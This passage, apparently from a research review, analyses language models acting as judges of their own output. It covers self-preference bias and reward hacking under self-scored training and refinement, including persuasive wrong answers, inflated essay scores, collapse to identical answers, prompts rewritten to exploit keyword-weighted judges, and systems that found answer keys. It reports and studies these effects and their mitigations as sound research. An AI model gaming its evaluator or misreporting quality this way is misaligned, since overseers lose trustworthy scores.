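GPT-4o's average is below 50% mainly because it nearly always preferred AI text to human text. Without the set that compares the two, its average is about 49%, still no better than guessing.

The *Art or Artifice?* row shows progress. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about these stories barely more often than chance would predict, while o3 chose the same story as the experts 85% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, because picking the better of two stories is easier than answering 14 separate questions about each, especially when one comes from the *New Yorker*. Still, o3's result shows that models can now recognize literary quality to some extent.

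The edited paragraphs are the most troubling case for self-improvement. Expert writers had removed clichés, needless explanation and overwrought phrasing from AI drafts, and all three OpenAI models agreed with the experts' choices less often than random guessing would. If such a model chose between its own draft and a revision an expert would prefer, it could easily keep the draft.

In the last row, the trained model did no better than chance at predicting ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers, though it matched experts' choices in most of the other sets. The users' votes may be noisier, since even the best model in the benchmark matched only about 60% of them. They may also reflect different priorities.

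### How much a weak judge can help

Agreement only slightly above 50% can still be useful, because Best-of-N compares many candidates. Suppose that the scores and the readers' opinions of passages for one prompt both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The chance that they agree about two random passages is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ passages raises expected quality by $\rho\, m_N$ standard deviations, where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. $m_N$ is about 2.25 for 50 passages.

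If a judge has 53.9% agreement, the average in *Beyond Correctness*, its scores have a correlation of about 0.12 with quality. The passage it picks from 50 would be better than a random one about 58% of the time. At 70.2% agreement, which GPT-4.1 achieved on the Reddit stories, the correlation is about 0.59, and the pick would be better about 85% of the time. At 50% agreement, picking from 50 passages is no better than generating one, and below 50%, adding candidates makes the result worse.

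These estimates are optimistic for self-scores because they assume that no two passages tie and that the judge is as accurate about the best passages as about the rest. If the judge overrates some feature of the text, the highest scores may go to the passages with the most of it, so that quality falls as scores rise.

Selecting outputs by score can work well when the judge has learned what experts value. Chakrabarty and colleagues used their trained model to score 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts. Nine professional writers, who did not see the scores, then ranked the highest-scoring edit, a randomly chosen edit and the original draft. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The random edit was a demanding comparison because the researchers had already discarded any edit that scored below the draft.

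Larger score differences also predicted writers' preferences more reliably. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Best-of-N can therefore work for creative writing, but the judge in this experiment had learned from about 1,000 paragraphs that experts had edited, outside information that a self-score lacks.

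## Whether models favour their own text

A judge trained on experts' edits could choose well among AI drafts, but in self-scoring the model judges its own drafts. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text by others. The term doesn't imply that the model knows which text it wrote.

A model judge that usually picks its own text may do so because that text is better. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore need separate evidence of quality, such as readers' judgments, a checkable answer or the votes of other models.

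### Recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The researchers showed each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

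When two of these models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. The total would be exactly 100% if they judged quality the same way, so both models must have favoured their own summaries on some articles.

GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The trained models' summaries had not improved, so better writing can't explain the change.

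The researchers call this evidence for a causal link, not proof. The training may instead have taught the models to pick their own summary whenever they saw two, and this habit may have carried over to the question about quality. The unrelated tasks don't rule this out, because they didn't directly reward picking the model's own summary. The experiment also had no human ratings of the summaries, so it doesn't show how much of the preference was undeserved.

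GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference when they rated summaries one at a time, which is how the judge in the ICRL writing experiment rates passages. But when GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it nearly always answered no, even when the summary was its own. A model may therefore favour its own text without being able to identify it.

### Familiar text

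*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight models' verdicts with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest in the study, while three models slightly underrated their own answers.

This measure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so the exceptions may include many close calls and unusual votes. Even a neutral judge would probably agree with people less often on the exceptions.

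Wataoka and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because it is familiar to them. Most of the judges favoured predictable (low-perplexity) answers more strongly than people did. For four of six models, this pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like self-preference. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

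An experiment that changed the style of the answers gives this account some support. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive style before they were judged. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on its own answers and the verdicts of a panel of other models fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

### Bias over repeated revisions

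*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own work. It tested six models on translation, maths and writing a text that included about 30 given concepts. Each revision was kept only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The paper defined bias as the average self-score minus the average true score.

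For translations from Yoruba to English, a human rater scored 50 outputs per model before and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's overestimate grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes as one about four rats that had developed it. Two revisions changed little except the phrasing, and the human score stayed at −11, but GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0.

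The translations had become more fluent by an automatic measure, but a judge that gives fluency too much weight can miss a mistake in meaning. When a program with access to a correct translation marked the errors instead, GPT-4 repaired the sentence about the mice almost completely.

The overestimate can grow even if the judge treats all authors alike, so its growth is not by itself evidence of self-preference. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring revisions will also keep some that were scored too high by mistake. Choosing among many candidates has the same effect, and a small Llama 2 model's overestimate rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

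Another experiment by Xu, Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing self-preference. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too low, but after paraphrasing those translations themselves, they scored them more generously relative to their true quality. The paraphrasing mostly made the translations worse, but the models scored them as improved.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

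Stronger models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on maths, factual questions and programming, where they could check every answer. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

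The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion weights, chose its own maths answer in 55% of all comparisons. When exactly one answer was right and the model chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

That figure alone doesn't show that the judge favoured its own answer because it had written it. A model that misunderstands a problem may prefer any answer based on the same misunderstanding. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the extra probability that the judge gives to its own answer:

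| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Extra probability compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, everyday requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

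Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's inferior news summary than its own. These results weaken the conclusion of Panickssery and colleagues, although GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior and may also be biased.

The remaining preference was strongest in some of the larger models. This seems to contradict *Beyond the Surface*, which found less bias in larger models: Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B model. But a judge that guesses chooses its own answer half the time, so guessing could explain most of the small model's excess against a much stronger opponent. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but some of them seem more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong. The evidence for this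 on maths is thin, because Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B.

### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

Chen, Wei and colleagues also had judges reason before giving a verdict. The table shows how often each judge chose its own wrong maths answer over a right one. The last column is for separate reasoning models built on matching base models.

| Base model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Reasoning model |
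|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama, 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen, 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen, 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

With their stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models. Both results can be true, because reasoning may help a judge find mistakes in any answer without removing its extra preference for its own. When a model scores its own answers to maths problems, finding mistakes matters more than removing that preference.

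Reasoning does less to prevent self-preference on open-ended requests. In *Beyond the Surface*, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B chose its own answers 4.8 points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.6 points for the ordinary version.

### When a bonus cancels out

These experiments compare texts by different authors, but in Best-of-N and ICRL prompting, every candidate comes from the same model. Let $q(y)$ be the score that an accurate judge would give to candidate $y$, and $b(y)$ the bonus that the model adds to its own text. The self-score is

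$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y).$$

The judge ranks a worse candidate $y_1$ above a better candidate $y_2$ only if

$$b(y_1) - b(y_2) > q(y_2) - q(y_1).$$

If every candidate gets the same bonus, the ranking doesn't change. A model could therefore overrate all its own work and still choose its best answer.

An equal bonus matters when the program compares scores with a fixed standard. If a loop stops at a score of 8 and the model adds 2 points to everything it writes, the loop accepts work that deserves a 6. A scale with a maximum can also hide differences. With a bonus of 3 on a ten-point scale, passages that deserve 7, 8 and 9 all receive 10, so the judge can't rank them.

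A model that favours its own text may not favour all of it equally. If judges prefer familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, a model will inflate the score of its most predictable passage more than the scores of its more unusual ones. Choosing by self-score would then favour typical writing, even when the same model wrote every candidate.

### Shared blind spots

A bonus also fails to cancel when the generator makes a mistake in some answers and the judge misses it. Suppose a model consistently calculates 27 − 4 as 24. For the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 9, it might propose (3 × 9 − 4) × 1, which equals 23. As the judge, it would make the same mistake and accept the answer. It would also reject the correct solution, 3 × 9 − 4 + 1, because it would calculate 25. Checking the arithmetic with SymPy would catch the mistake.

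In creative writing, the shared problem can be a habit rather than an error, such as explaining metaphors. Before the required sentence "I'm a living furnace", one draft might explain that the narrator's anger feels like heat, while another lets the reader work this out. A judge asked about coherence may reward the first draft for its explicit link, although readers may prefer the second. Expert writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment removed such needless explanation from AI drafts. If every draft has the habit, it doesn't affect the ranking, and selection can't remove it.

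Roytburg and colleagues' control deliberately excludes most shared blind spots, because a judge that also accepts another model's mistake isn't favouring itself. Their 89.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how safe self-scoring is, since a wrong answer does the same harm in the loop whether the judge accepts it because of who wrote it or because it fails to detect the mistake.

### Judges from the same family

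Having a different model from the same developer judge the text may not solve the problem. In a test with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The judges favoured answers by related models by about the same amount. Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to prevent this bias, because revealing the models' names slightly reduced it.

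Models differ in whether they favour text from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on feedback from Qwen models than other judges were. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. Self-preference can also depend on the subject. According to *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), earlier research found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but underrated its own medical ones.

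A judge from another model family is a better safeguard, but it may still share some biases with the model it scores, and averaging several judges' scores can't remove a bias they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of a text's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

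This matters for the ICRL writing comparisons, where GPT-4.1 wrote the passages and scored them itself. Song and colleagues name AlpacaEval 2 as the final evaluation but don't name the judge model. The default judge is GPT-4 Turbo, according to Tatsu Lab's software documentation, *alpaca eval*. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the software added GPT-4.1 as an option in August 2025. With either judge, the writer, the self-scorer and the final judge would all be OpenAI models.

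A judge that favoured all OpenAI text equally would not explain ICRL's wins, because the competing methods also used GPT-4.1. The self-scores could explain some of the wins if they encouraged a habit that the final judge also rewarded. Best-of-N selected passages directly by self-score and did worst, which counts against a strong preference shared by the self-scorer and the judge. However, ICRL had 50 rounds to develop such a habit, while Best-of-N could choose only from independent attempts. A judge from another developer could test whether the wins depend on OpenAI's models, but only human readers could detect a habit that all the available judges reward.

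## What happens when a model is pushed to raise its own score

A judge's mistake does little harm if few answers trigger it. Those answers become more common when a program keeps selecting the highest-scoring answers or trains the model to write more like them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure. This doesn't require intent, because training reinforces any answer that scored well, whether it was right or only looked right.

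### How optimization finds a judge's errors

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and all of the persuasive ones. Its false acceptance rate is about 11% and its false rejection rate is 20%, so it looks useful. Now suppose each round of training multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of acceptance, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

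| Rounds of training | Right answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 32% |
| 1 | 75% | 3% | 65% |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | 81% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 85% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% | 95% |
| 30 | 4% | 96% | 99% |

Accuracy triples in three rounds because training removes the plainly wrong answers. After that, nearly every answer is either right or wrong but persuasive, and the judge accepts the persuasive ones more often. If $p$ is the share of right answers and $a$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the next round's share of right answers is $0.8p/a$. That share grows only while $a$ is below 80%.

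The covariance between weight and quality is positive for the starting model's answers but negative for later ones, although the judge has not changed. The judge's acceptance rate rises in every round, so the self-score does not show when accuracy starts to fall. Testing the judge before training would probably not reveal the problem either, because a sample of 100 answers would contain only about one persuasive mistake.

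### Essays revised for their own judge

Reward hacking can also happen without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model served as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote feedback and scored the essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author used the feedback and scores to rewrite it.

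The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 scored its own revisions much higher than the readers did. In the last round, the readers' scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. The two sets of scores agreed well only on conventions, where both kept rising. On the other qualities, the readers' scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in later rounds.

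A second GPT-3.5 judge saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback, and had no influence on the revisions. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so using a model as the judge can't by itself explain the inflation.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. When both saw one round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the readers' scores. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same history mattered more than its length, though three shared rounds produced a wider gap than one. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

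With only 23 essays in each condition, the gap may be real even though it is not statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4, whose later revisions readers also judged to be better.

The judge in the ICRL writing loop doesn't receive the earlier passages or scores, which makes it more like the judge whose scores stayed close to the human readers' scores. But that other judge never guided the revisions, so the author couldn't adapt to its weaknesses. The ICRL generator receives its judge's scores for 50 rounds, so some of the rise in its coherence scores could still come from reward hacking.

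### Training that makes errors more convincing

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that repeatedly trains a model using the scores it gives its own outputs. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's aim as improving how well a model follows instructions, which is usually a matter of opinion. When a similar method is applied to maths, the self-scores can be compared with the correct answers.

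In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights wrote answers in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The same model judged the answers, and Zhou trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to favour the accepted ones. Zhou then checked the results against the correct answers, which the judge was never given.

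After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, while accuracy barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou ran the same kind of training with rewards for correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy stayed almost the same. This suggests that the self-score, not the training algorithm, caused the inflation.

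If $a$ is now the model's accuracy, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FAR} - a\,\text{FRR} \le 1-a.$$

If a model is right 20% of the time, its self-assigned scores can therefore overstate its accuracy by up to 80 points, compared with only 16 if it is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its starting accuracy was 83.6% and the gap after training was 8.6 points. GPT-4.1's short-format answers to Game of 24 were right only 6% of the time, so its scores could overstate its accuracy by up to 94 points.

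The new errors were not crude tricks. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before and neatly presented, but their arithmetic was wrong. They also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
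| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, the three judges in the last row unanimously accepted 581 of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, Zhou would have expected about 497. Requiring all three to agree therefore helped less than their individual error rates would suggest.

A stricter judge was harder to exploit. When Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B as both generator and judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the score inflation was weaker. This supports testing a judge on the generator's own mistakes before training.

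### Training on Countdown

Self-scores worked better on Countdown, the number puzzle with a changing target. He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, on 4,000 puzzles with three or four numbers. Each model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. They compared rewards based on these judgments with rewards based on the true result and on the model's confidence.

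Both models reached higher accuracy with their own verdicts as rewards than with confidence rewards. Around step 200, the share of correct verdicts fell, which the researchers attribute to training pushing the generator to exploit the judge. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the number of truly correct answers kept rising.

Training can still work with a judge of such modest accuracy, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong answers to the same puzzle.

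He and colleagues compared two judge prompts. They adapted the first from RLSR, an earlier method for training models on Countdown. It asks the model to confirm that the expression:

- contains only the given numbers;
- uses each of them exactly once;
- is a valid expression and not an equation;
- equals the target.

The second prompt contains the same checks but describes the procedure in more detail. The model must reject an empty or malformed answer immediately and must not look for a solution of its own. It must also calculate the expression's value and allow only a tiny rounding error.

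The 1.7-billion-weight base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, learned only with the second prompt. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both. It started above 60% accuracy, better than the base model's final result, and finished above 80%. The researchers conclude that self-checking depends on the ability to follow instructions. They did not test which line of the second prompt made the difference.

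They classify this reward as external because it relies on a checking procedure instead of the model's confidence. But the model carries out the procedure itself, so an arithmetic mistake can still earn a reward. The result shows that a self-score can support training when the check is short and specific, but not that the same would happen with the ICRL judge, which scores unfinished attempts.

### How long the gains last

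Many researchers reward a model when its answers agree with each other, instead of asking it to grade them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model write 32 answers to each problem. Every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0.

At first, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers (labelled training). With two of the three training sets, the model matched the best results of labelled training on separate competition problems. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with labelled training kept improving. Self-training on DAPO peaked at about 75% of the final performance of labelled training.

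After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree. When the collapse happened, the self-score suddenly jumped and the model's outputs began to differ sharply from the original model's.

In tests on a smaller Qwen3 model, He and colleagues found that changing the training settings mainly affected when training collapsed. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for one pass through the data. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

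More votes make the most common answer a more reliable estimate of the answer the model is most likely to give, but they also push the model towards that answer faster. If that answer is wrong, a more precise self-score can therefore make the collapse happen sooner.

With two other confidence rewards, the model could raise its score without solving more problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the response, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

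The time to collapse also depends on the model, ranging from 34 to 383 steps across seven models. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on correct answers. He et al. therefore propose using a short self-training run to choose a model for later labelled training. This test doesn't require correct answers to the training problems, and it used less than a fifth of the tokens that full labelled training did.

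In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, though that answer may be wrong. All its attempts then earn the same reward, so training has no signal for changing the model further.

Even so, small-scale self-training can do more than make a model's original majority answers more common. For example, He and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 maths models on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition without showing them the answers. The larger model's average accuracy reached 68.1%, against 50.8% for a majority vote of 1,024 answers from the same model before training. The smaller model reached 48.9%, against 37.3%.

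If training had only reinforced the original majority answer to each problem, the model could not have scored higher than that majority vote. Some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, probably because learning on one problem affected others. The larger model's gain is equivalent to solving about five more of the 30 problems.

A model that reaches high accuracy by training on its own score can still lose that accuracy if training continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on GSM8K. The reward was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the level reached by training with known answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the self-score kept rising.

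The model's solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or including empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". This makes Zhou's formula less reassuring. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 points, but that maximum rises if training lowers its accuracy.

### Frozen and separate judges

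A frozen judge keeps its original weights while the generator trains, so it can't become more lenient. But the generator can still learn to exploit the judge's existing mistakes. Zhou measured this by having the original judge evaluate answers from before and after training. On a sample of problems, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%.

In the GSM8K experiment with "Yes" probabilities, freezing the Qwen3 judge instead of letting it change with the generator also made little difference. With frozen judges from two other model families, accuracy again peaked early and then began to fall. Averaging the scores of four models made the self-score smoother but didn't prevent the later collapse.

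Freezing worked better in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment because they froze the answers instead of a judge. Before training, they stored the original model's majority-vote answer to each problem. Training against these stored answers was much more stable than using new votes at every step, and performed about as well.

A stored answer can be wrong, but the generator can't change it by writing more persuasively or by giving the same answer to every problem. A frozen judge evaluates each new response, so new wording can raise the score without improving the answer. Stored answers suit maths problems with a single result, but not Game of 24, where many expressions are correct, or creative writing, where there is no answer to store.

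A separately trained judge can help if its training adds knowledge that the generator lacks. The judge that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on experts' edits chose well among 20 versions of a text. But that task puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than hundreds of training steps do, so the result doesn't show how accurate the judge would remain during training.

### Rubrics and independent answers

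Detailed rubrics can make a judge stricter and more consistent. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, one Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters writes questions, answers them and judges both. Under its rubric, an answer with any factual, logical or calculation error scores at most 3 out of 10. Correct answers with small omissions or formatting problems score 4 to 7, and only flawless answers can score 8 or more.

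The model also gets a higher reward for answers that the judge scores highly and for questions whose answers score poorly, so its roles compete. To discourage impossible questions, the judge also scores each question for clarity and solvability, and the program keeps only those that score at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54% across several benchmarks, but this is the effect of the whole system, not the rubrics alone. The judge earns a reward only for presenting its score in the right format, so its reward does not directly encourage accurate verdicts.

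Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking in the essay experiment, where both roles had a detailed rubric with sample essays and scores. A rubric can even show the generator what to imitate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote another model's prompt to raise that model's scores. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the system made the model begin every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of them. This raised the scores without improving the explanations.

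Zhou found that the order of the judge's work mattered more than a general instruction to check carefully. When a prompt told the judge to solve the problem and compare its result with the proposed answer, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, because the proposed answer influenced its solution. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of them. The false acceptance rate stayed at zero when this version was used as the training reward.

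A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which explains the improvement. Its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% in this experiment. The 71.9% rate under the first prompt shows that the judge was not solving the problems independently.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Here the judge was a far better solver than the generator, whose answers were right only about 20% of the time because the format prevented reasoning. The judge would reject most correct answers to problems it can't solve.

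Two correct expressions in Game of 24 may look different, so a judge can't just compare them. It could instead calculate an expression's value before being told that the target is 24. GPT-4's arithmetic on random expressions was more accurate when the prompt didn't mention 24, which suggests that this could help. Creative writing has no equivalent, because a judge that writes its own story first still has to decide which story is better.

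### Anchoring scores to known answers

Giving the judge a few correct answers can help keep accuracy from falling. In the GSM8K experiment with "Yes" probabilities, some of the judge's prompts included the correct answer to the training problem. When 10% of the prompts included it, accuracy stayed stable during long training. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The form of the reward may explain why 1% was nearly enough. The reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which falls steeply as that probability approaches zero. If the judge gives a persuasive wrong answer a 99% chance of being correct and a correct answer 90%, the wrong answer's reward is about 0.1 higher. A judge that can see the true answer might give the wrong one a chance of one in a million, which lowers its reward by about 13.8. A 1% chance of that penalty lowers the average reward by about 0.14, which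 is more than the 0.1 gained by being persuasive.

This explanation is only a possibility, and it would not apply to a score from 0 to 10, which limits the penalty for a bad answer. Occasional anchors are unnecessary in Game of 24 because SymPy can check every finished expression with very little compute. They are more useful where each check takes a lot of effort.

The anchors in this experiment were also the same kind of problem as the rest of the training, so known answers to maths problems may not keep a judge of stories accurate. In the creative writing task, a program can check for the four required sentences, but it can't stop the model from learning to write whatever the judge mistakes for coherence.

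Outside checks need protection too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that systems that found the answer key scored 100% on six sets of tests, while runs that did not use it scored 35% to 89%.

### Easier problems, early stopping and human checks

Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They chose these problems by either the original model's accuracy or how often its answers agreed, and the second method needs no correct answers. Performance kept improving over three passes through the easier problems and became comparable to that of a model trained with labels on the full set. This fits the sharpening account, since the model's most common answer is more likely to be right on easy problems.

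Stopping training early can preserve the gains even when a later collapse is likely. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to those problems to choose when to stop. Accuracy on several other test sets peaked at nearly the same time, so a small labelled sample was enough. Without labels, the sudden jump in the self-score could serve as a warning, but in their experiment it came when performance was already deteriorating.

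For writing, people have to check the results. In the essay experiment, most of the improvement that readers saw with GPT-3.5 came from the first revision. Stopping there would have avoided the later decline, but anyone following the judge's own scores would have kept revising.

The sample that people check has to be large enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. If each project counts once, 80% is 12 of the 15 projects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 96%. The 80% is also too optimistic because the developers tuned the judge on those same projects.

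Researchers could test the ICRL writing loop by asking readers to compare passages from rounds 10 and 50 without telling them which is which. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 5 with 400. If the self-scores kept rising but readers did not prefer the later passages, the extra rounds would not be worth running.

People also need to repeat the checks, because the judge's error rate changes as the generator's answers change. In the example with persuasive wrong answers, someone who checked 50 accepted answers after round 3 would find about four mistakes. After round 10, the same check would find about 14, although the judge's acceptance rate would have risen by only four percentage points.
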